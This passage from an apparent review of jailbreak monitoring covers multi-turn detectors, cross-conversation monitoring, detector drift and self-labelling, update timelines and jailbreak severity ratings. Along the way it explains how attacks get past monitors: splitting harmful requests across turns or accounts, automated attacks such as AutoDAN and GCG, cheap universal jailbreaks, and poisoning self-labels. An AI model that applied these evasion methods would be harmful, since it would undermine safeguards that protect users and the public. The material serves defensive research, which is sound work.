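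### Scoring each turn and adding up the evidence

A third design scores each turn and then combines the scores. Taking the highest score is no use if every turn looks nearly harmless, but adding the scores can reveal a pattern. Yan and colleagues use a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If *s*ₜ is the risk score for turn *t*, on a scale where 0 means a probability of 50%, and *κ* is the average score in harmless conversations, the running total is

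*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *κ*)

The total starts at 0, and the monitor raises a flag when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose *κ* is −3 (about 5%), the threshold is 5, and the pupil's messages score −3, −1, −1 and −1. A score of −1 is only about 27%, but the total goes from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6, and the monitor flags the fourth message. Because the total cannot fall below 0, an attacker cannot use a long harmless introduction to offset later messages.

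But the sum doesn't capture how the messages fit together. If the pupil writing a cartoon asked for another mildly rude detail instead of a real name, the total would still reach 6. A student of computer security could also reach a high total by asking legitimate questions.

Yan and colleagues therefore score each turn using the chat model's hidden states, which reflect the whole conversation so far. When the running total is high but still below the threshold, a small network predicts the next three turns several times, with attack messages in some versions and harmless ones in others. The monitor raises an early flag if the two sets of predictions differ enough. Without these predictions, the average lead fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53. Without the running total, the lead rose to 1.49 turns, but the false positive rate increased from 7.9% to 13.8%.

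Even a 7.9% false-alarm rate means stopping about one harmless conversation in thirteen. GPT-4o wrote those conversations, and the researchers replaced any that their classifiers flagged, so real ones could be harder to classify. They tested only one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. In a related comparison, the version that followed the order of turns had an AUROC of 0.908, while a version that processed each turn independently had 0.517, hardly better than guessing.

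### A hierarchical detector for long conversations

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, combine separate reading with a joint judgement. They work at Zscaler, a security company, and published their detector in June 2026. It has two levels:

- A language model with 278 million parameters reads each message separately, whether it comes from the user or the assistant. It produces a summary of 768 numbers for the message and a similar list for every token.
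- A smaller four-layer network compares the summaries, taking account of their order and who wrote each message. It can also look back at individual tokens anywhere in the conversation, then gives the probability of a jailbreak.

Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens as one text would take 37.7 million comparisons per layer if every token were compared with every other. Reading them separately takes 1.6 million, and the second level adds relatively few. Hu and colleagues do not report measured speeds, so it is unclear how much time this would save in practice.

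An operator could store the first level's results and process only the newest message. It would have to keep up to about 4.7 million numbers per conversation, compared with about 6,000 for DeepContext's state, but the detector can then go back to an exact word, such as "cheese" in the rhyme about Tom, when a later message makes it important.

The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. They labelled a conversation as a jailbreak if any reply contained harmful content that the user had obtained through manipulation, so an attempt that the model refuses throughout counts as safe. They note that datasets differ on whether the label covers all attempts or only successful ones. The paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators.

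The test used 8,182 safe conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks. The detector saw each conversation without its final reply:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Flags that were correct | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Same first level, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |

The middle row shows how much worse a detector does when it merely averages what it has learned from separate messages. The comparison with Claude is less informative, because the hierarchical detector had trained on data similar to the test data. Four collections supplied most of the ordinary training conversations and 81% of the safe test conversations. The researchers removed duplicates, but conversations from one collection can still share a style. They also generated 55% of the test jailbreaks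 themselves. If one conversation in a thousand were a jailbreak, only about 3% of the detector's flags would be correct.

The detector reads only the last 24 messages, or 12 exchanges, and only the first 256 tokens of each message. The longest test conversation had 102 messages, so by the end the detector was no longer reading its opening. It would also skip most of a 600-token reply.

Hu and colleagues tested only the final verdict, which is the largest gap for a live monitor. They define a score for each turn and the first turn at which it crosses the threshold, but don't evaluate either. They trained their detector on whole conversations, and Li, Sheng and colleagues' results for single replies suggest it could raise many more false flags on unfinished conversations.

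The studies differ in what they record about timing:

| Study | Does it measure the turn of detection? |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No, only the final verdict |
| *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* | No, only whether the detector flagged any turn |
| Albrethsen and colleagues | Yes, counted from the start of the conversation |
| Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik | Yes, but the paper counts back from the start of the attack in one place and from the end of the conversation in another |
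| Yan and colleagues | Yes, counted back from the first harmful reply |

Only Yan and colleagues' measure shows whether a flag came before the harm, and it depends heavily on how the classifiers define harm. No study compares all the designs on the same conversations by the turn at which each detects an attempt. An operator with limited computing power could keep a running state for every conversation and have a guard model reread the history only when the risk rises. This cascade would resemble those that already check single exchanges.

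### Patterns across conversations and accounts

The pupil could instead request each line of the rhyme in a new conversation, or from a friend's account, and put the lines together on paper. No conversation would contain the whole rhyme, so a monitor that kept a full record of each conversation but examined them separately would still miss it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that examine one prompt at a time missed harmful use divided in this way.

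Developers usually look for such patterns in stored conversations. The evidence appears only after several conversations, and searching for it takes a lot of computation. Checking every pair among 10 million exchanges would take about 50 trillion comparisons. Somebody then has to work out whether similar requests come from one person with a plan or from thirty pupils doing the same homework.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) summarise a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against thirty targets. Software outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic later uncovered it by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues add that threat reports from OpenAI and Google also describe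 distributed misuse. These reports show that slower review finds real attacks, but not how many it misses, because a company can report only the attacks it has found.

Brown and colleagues also built a faster alternative. Their monitor scores each request for suspicion and places it in a group of similar requests from all users. It compares the request with the centre of each group instead of with every stored request. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

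One study hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, a monitor that looked across conversations caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The cross-conversation monitor also flagged attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than in this test.

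Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same text in different accounts.

### The cost to privacy

A monitor that judges one exchange at a time can delete the text afterwards, but searching across conversations requires the operator to keep them. If the service with 10 million exchanges a day stored them for 30 days, it would hold 300 million. At one attempt in 10,000, only 30,000 would be jailbreak attempts. The rest would be other people's questions about their health, work or families, which staff could search and a thief could steal. Deleting text sooner reduces this risk, but a 30-day store would never contain the whole of an attempt spread over three months.

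Connecting accounts also risks counting one person's requests against a stranger. In an early version of Brown and colleagues' monitor, ambiguous requests stayed in a group's memory too long and caused many false positives. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious requests, but a class of security students could still look like a coordinated attack.

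Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that operators track DeepContext's running state instead of storing and reading large logs. The state takes up far less space, but it may still reveal what a conversation was about, and a reviewer can't read it to check whether a flag was fair. Keeping text only from flagged conversations would better protect most users' privacy, but it would discard the harmless-looking pieces that reviewers need to recognise a divided attempt.

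## How fast must a monitor be updated, and where do the new labels come from?

After a monitor is deployed, attackers change their methods and ordinary users ask about new things. Researchers call these changes drift. The faster the drift, the more often an operator has to update the monitor, and every update needs labels for new exchanges. Piet and colleagues built *JailbreaksOverTime* to measure drift and to test whether a detector could label its own new training data.

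### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

The benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks are those left after the relabelling of JailbreakHub. The other 3,000 are partly simulated and come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate how many votes each of 76 jailbreaks had on each day.

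They then assumed two kinds of attacker. Novices use well-known jailbreaks, so their chance of picking one is proportional to its votes. Experienced users follow trends, so what matters for them is how fast the votes are rising. Suppose an attacker is choosing between two jailbreaks, one with 300 votes that gains 1 that day and another with 20 that gains 9. A novice would pick the first about 94% of the time, and an experienced user would pick the second 90% of the time. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, with an equal chance of using either rule, and added a different harmful question to each.

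This method gives a plausible picture of how jailbreaks spread, but nobody recorded how often people used them. The 76 texts also appear about 39 times each on average, with only the question changed, so a detector that has learned one of them can easily recognise later copies.

### What a fixed detector loses

The main detector is a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, fine-tuned to classify prompts before the chat model answers. Piet and colleagues trained it on human-labeled data from the first month and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At the service with 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, it would miss 2 a day at first and 55 a day by the end.

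The 5.5% miss rate in the last month applies when the detector may flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Allowing it to flag 1% would have cut the miss rate to 2.5%, but it would have flagged ten times as many harmless prompts. The detector's confidence fell gradually over the nine months, which suggested a remedy with a smaller downside.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

In self-labelling, the current detector classifies every prompt that arrives during the week. The researchers treat its verdicts as correct, add them to the training data and train a new version for the following week. After the first month, nobody labels anything by hand. For comparison, Piet and colleagues also retrained a detector each week with a correct human label for every prompt:

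| Method | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

They repeated this experiment ten times. The margin of error was about 2 percentage points without retraining and less than 0.1 with it. Retraining once a month was also enough to catch 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the last month.

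A detector can learn from its own verdicts as long as each change in the jailbreak attempts is small enough for the current version to recognise. Suppose pupils first ask the homework assistant to play a rude character, later a rude parrot, and later still a rude parrot in a school play. A detector trained on requests for the rude character may still recognise most of the parrot requests and label them as jailbreak attempts. The next version learns from those examples, so it has a better chance of recognising the school play requests.

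Piet and colleagues also looked for the point at which self-labelling breaks down. The first four rows use the main detector, and the last two use cheaper ones that started with a month of human labels and retrained weekly:

| Set-up | False positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
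| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| TinyLlama, a model a third of the size | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier on top of an unchanged 3B model | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

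With human labels, every version caught at least 99.6% of jailbreaks. The detectors that use less compute could therefore learn the new jailbreaks, but their own mistaken labels held them back. Retraining made the detector in the last row worse. It also made the main detector worse at a 1% false positive rate when that detector started with only a week of human labels. It caught 97.5% with weekly retraining, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

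Another attempt to save money had a similar result. When Piet and colleagues retrained the main detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%, at a 1% false positive rate. Those prompts ought to be the most informative, but a detector is also most likely to mislabel them. The researchers ran each of these variations only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

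### Self-labels when attempts are rare

About one in six prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* is a jailbreak, far more than on a real service. The precision formula shows how much this matters for self-labelling. For a detector that catches 99.7% of attempts and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, it gives:

| Traffic | Share of attempts | Share of "jailbreak" labels that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreaksOverTime* | 16.6% | 99.5% |
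| ToxicChat | 1.75% | 95% |
| WildChat | 0.27% | 73% |
| The service with 10 million exchanges a day | 0.01% | 9% |

An operator who used the method unchanged on the last service would train the monitor's next version on ten harmless examples labelled as jailbreaks for every real jailbreak. The published result therefore doesn't show that self-labelling would work there, even if jailbreaks changed as slowly as they did in 2023.

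Labelling every prompt by hand is impractical for the large service, where it would take about 1.1 million hours a week at 57 seconds per prompt. At the same rate, one person could label the benchmark's roughly 540 prompts a week in nine hours.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effects

A detector cannot label an attack correctly if it doesn't recognise it at all. For such attacks, Piet and colleagues developed Active Monitoring, the procedure that tests whether the text around a harmful request also works with other requests. It has four steps:

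1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the chat model's reply. Only exchanges with a harmful reply go further.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the harmful question from the text around it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system inserts ten test questions into the surrounding text, one at a time, and a Mistral model answers them. Each question asks for a different kind of harm, and the researchers chose questions that the model consistently refuses without a jailbreak.
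4. The moderation tool classifies the ten replies. If they contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

The last step counts kinds of harm because counting harmful replies could mislead. Suppose a pupil writes a long story whose only purpose is to get a mocking rhyme about Tom. The model may ignore all ten test questions and mock Tom in every reply. The ten harmful replies contain only one kind of harm, so the system correctly concludes that the story is not a universal jailbreak.

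At a 1% false positive rate, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector did better on both measures. But Active Monitoring needs no training and does not depend on wording, so its accuracy stayed the same over the ten months.

The difference showed when Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which appears in the benchmark. The last two columns count only the attacks that produced a harmful reply:

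| Attack method | Prompts | Produced a harmful reply | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by Active Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |

A detector that caught 99.7% of one year's jailbreaks missed at least 86% of the successful attacks made with these methods. Active Monitoring also missed many of them, mainly because the second step often failed when part of the prompt was nonsense.

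The method also takes a lot of computation. In one of the researchers' tests, the moderation tool wrongly flagged 1.14% of the texts. At that rate, the service with 10 million exchanges a day would send about 114,000 harmless ones to the second step each day, and Mistral would have to generate over a million extra replies. An operator could reduce the computation by testing only a sample, since a jailbreak that becomes popular will appear in many more exchanges and so have more chances of being found.

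Correcting the detector automatically with Active Monitoring brought little benefit. When Active Monitoring relabelled the prompts that the detector had let through, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. At the large service, that would mean catching one more attempt and flagging about 10,000 more harmless exchanges each day. Piet and colleagues see more promise in showing Active Monitoring's findings to human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training data.

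### Blocking hides some of the labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* replays old prompts, so nothing the detector does affects the data. A live monitor changes its own future training data, because blocking a message prevents the reply that would have shown whether the message worked:

| What the monitor did | What the log contains | What an annotator can still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Let the exchange through | The message and the whole reply | Whether it was an attempt and whether it succeeded |
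| Stopped the reply partway | The message and part of the reply | Whether it was an attempt, and sometimes whether it was succeeding |
| Blocked the message | Only the message | Whether it was an attempt |

If the monitor blocks every rude-character message, the school will never learn which ones the assistant would have refused anyway. It therefore can't tell which blocks prevented harm, or whether a newer version of the assistant still needs them. Active Monitoring doesn't provide this information because it examines only exchanges that ended in a harmful reply.

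Blocking also makes mistakes harder to notice. If the monitor blocks the teacher's question about insults, the log will have no sensible answer to show that the question was harmless. Under self-labelling, the question becomes a training example of a jailbreak attempt, and the monitor's next version is more likely to block similar questions.

Missed attacks cause the opposite error. Suppose people use a new jailbreak 500 times a day and the detector recognises 14% of these uses, as it did with GCG. Each day, self-labelling adds 70 correct labels and 430 that wrongly mark the jailbreak as harmless. More frequent retraining would then train the detector on these errors sooner. An attacker who knew about the retraining could try to cause such errors deliberately. Piet and colleagues don't test this, because they assume that attackers don't know about the detector.

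An operator can recover some of the missing labels by having an isolated copy of the chat model answer a sample of blocked messages and letting only reviewers read the replies. A thousand such replies a day would add 0.01% to the large service's traffic, though the company would have to store some dangerous text securely. Shadow deployment also helps, because the new detector records its verdicts without blocking anything and so hides no replies. But any older monitor still in service will keep hiding the replies it blocks.

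### Where to look for mistakes

People can correct self-labels if they know which ones to check, and flags are fairly easy to check. At the large service, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate raises about 11,000 flags a day. A random sample of 500 would contain about 45 real attempts and 455 mistakes, and a reviewer could label them in eight hours. Before training on the self-labels, the operator would find out that most of the "jailbreak" labels were wrong.

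Missed attempts are much harder to find. If the monitor misses 430 uses of a new jailbreak among 10 million exchanges, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges contains at least one of them less than half the time. Labelling that sample would take about 158 hours.

Reviewing exchanges that scored just below the threshold finds more missed uses in the same time. Suppose half of the 430 missed uses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges. A random 500 of these would contain about 11 and would again take eight hours to review. The sample is a twentieth of the group, so the operator can multiply by 20 to estimate that the group contains about 220 missed uses.

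This estimate doesn't cover missed uses with low scores, and a truly new kind of attack may get only low scores. The operator therefore needs to choose some exchanges for review without relying on the detector, for example from harmful replies found by a moderation tool, outside reports, or a small random sample of all exchanges. It should also keep some of the reviewed exchanges out of training so that it has independent labels for testing the next version.

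It is uncertain how many human labels would be enough. Piet and colleagues compared having a human label every prompt after the initial period with using no human labels after it. They did not test labeling only some of the prompts, which is the practical choice.

### Old data and attackers who react

The data are from 2023, and jailbreaks may drift faster now. Piet and colleagues limited the benchmark to single prompts written by people, and expected completely new techniques to appear over longer periods. The attackers in the benchmark also never react to being blocked. On a live service, someone whose message is blocked can reword it a minute later, before the next weekly retraining.

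Attackers can now also produce new jailbreaks cheaply. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test by a non-profit that researches AI security. FAR.AI wrote software that combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity:

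| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

By comparison, JailbreakChat supplied 76 usable jailbreaks in ten months. The test shows that on some models an attacker whose jailbreak stops working can get another for less than $60. An operator who waits to see each new combination before training on it would always be behind. The test doesn't measure drift, because it was a single campaign and many of its jailbreaks share the same ingredients.

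More encouragingly, none of the 1,500 combinations worked reliably against the safeguards of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards can therefore defend against new mixtures of known techniques before anyone uses them. A technique missing from the list would still require an update.

### The update clock

Between the first use of a new jailbreak and the release of a monitor that stops it, the operator has to get through five stages. Suppose people use the jailbreak 500 times a day and the current monitor misses every use:

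| Stage | What has to happen | Time | Uses during this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices the jailbreak | 2 days | 1,000 |
| Labelling | People confirm it and collect examples | 1 day | 500 |
| Training | The developer trains a new version | Half a day | 250 |
| Testing | The developer runs it on harmless traffic and old attacks | 1 day | 500 |
| Release | The new version replaces the old one | Half a day | 250 |
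| Total | | 5 days | 2,500 |

These times are illustrative. If the developer retrains only once a week, the average wait between finishing the new labels and starting the next training run is 3.5 days, which adds 1,750 uses and brings the total to 4,250. Starting a training run as soon as the labels are ready would avoid this wait without speeding up any of the stages.

Delay does more harm when a jailbreak is spreading. If people use it 50 times on the first day and use doubles each day, they will have used it 1,550 times after five days and 12,750 times after eight. Few jailbreaks will double daily for long, but the votes on JailbreakChat show that a new one could quickly become one of the most popular.

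#### Discovery

A jailbreak may take much longer than two days to discover, since one that is kept private can go unnoticed for months. Outside researchers find some of these, but an AI Frontiers article argues that they lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies. It adds that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. About a month before the article appeared, Anthropic announced a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

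#### Labelling and training

The developer may have only a handful of examples when it starts to label a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed using a language model to generate many variations on the observed attacks, a step the paper calls jailbreak proliferation, and then fine-tuning a guard model on them. In the paper's tests, this substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks similar to the examples and also of less similar ones, but it made the guard model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

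The approach suits the attacks on which self-labelling fails, because a person supplies the first correct labels, so the detector doesn't have to recognise the attack beforehand. But it can begin only after someone has discovered the jailbreak, and the variations are useful only if they resemble what attackers try next.

Training itself doesn't have to take long. The main detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* was small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics processor. If the second stage of a cascade reads a written policy, the operator may be able to change the policy immediately and retrain the first stage later.

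#### Testing and release

A large service can quickly collect enough traffic to test a new version on harmless exchanges, though a developer under pressure may still be tempted to shorten the test. In one hour of shadow deployment, the new version would score about 417,000 exchanges and, at a 0.1% false positive rate, flag about 420. One person could review these in six to seven hours, and ten people in less than an hour. They could save more time by reviewing only the exchanges that the old version had not flagged.

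But an hour of traffic can be unrepresentative, because schools are closed at night and programmers use a service differently on Sundays. A developer in a hurry could release the new version after a short test, then watch its flags for a week and restore the old version if necessary. The developer should also rerun older attacks before release, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that a patch for one attack could greatly weaken detection of the others.

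### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 provides a dated case of a repair, though the dates are less precise than they first appear. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the export-control order, the company wrote that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's later account confirms that the order followed the report by Amazon researchers, so by the company's own account the suspension did turn on a reported jailbreak:

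| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues the order, and Anthropic suspends access for everyone |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |

The order lasted 18 days, but the classifier may have taken only a few of them to build. Anthropic does not say when the technique was discovered or when the classifier was finished, so the repair time is unknown. During the 18 days, the company also reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards.

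Suspending the model prevented further misuse while Anthropic worked on the repair, but it also cut off every harmless user. Anthropic then had no live Fable 5 traffic on which to test the new classifier, although it could have used stored exchanges or traffic to other models.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the urgency of this repair had little to do with how dangerous the technique was. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but comparing what a jailbroken model does with what other models can do is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

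### Which jailbreaks to fix first

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. It applies to jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, as Kumari notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
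|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The attacker gets roughly what an unguarded model could do |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep guiding the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

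The first two scores measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the last two measure how likely people are to find and use it. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain may still need fixing, but through a company's ordinary procedures.

The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. The final version may therefore differ, and nobody can yet know whether two companies would give the same jailbreak the same scores.

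The draft closely resembles a scale that Anthropic proposed in July, with five levels from 0 to 4. In that version, the four scores add up to a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or is more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique behind the Fable 5 suspension would probably have received that level.

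A jailbreak's severity rating can determine how quickly a company responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to start introducing preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Confirmation could take time if every company has to reproduce the attack separately. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, proposes that two government bodies centrally reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test it on models from different companies and rate its severity. The variants could also give developers training examples.

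None of the four scores measures how often people are using a jailbreak now. A jailbreak used 500 times a day needs a faster update than one used 5 times a day, even if each use does the same harm. The scores are also a poor guide for operators with other concerns. The rude-character trick would be useless to a hacker, but the school should still deal with it before more pupils hear of it. An operator could estimate how many times a jailbreak will be used before the next scheduled update, multiply that by the likely harm of each use, and run an extra update if the result is too high.

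Ratings also go out of date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. An operator who periodically re-rates old jailbreaks may find that some blocks no longer prevent much harm and, among those, can loosen the ones that stop the largest number of harmless requests.
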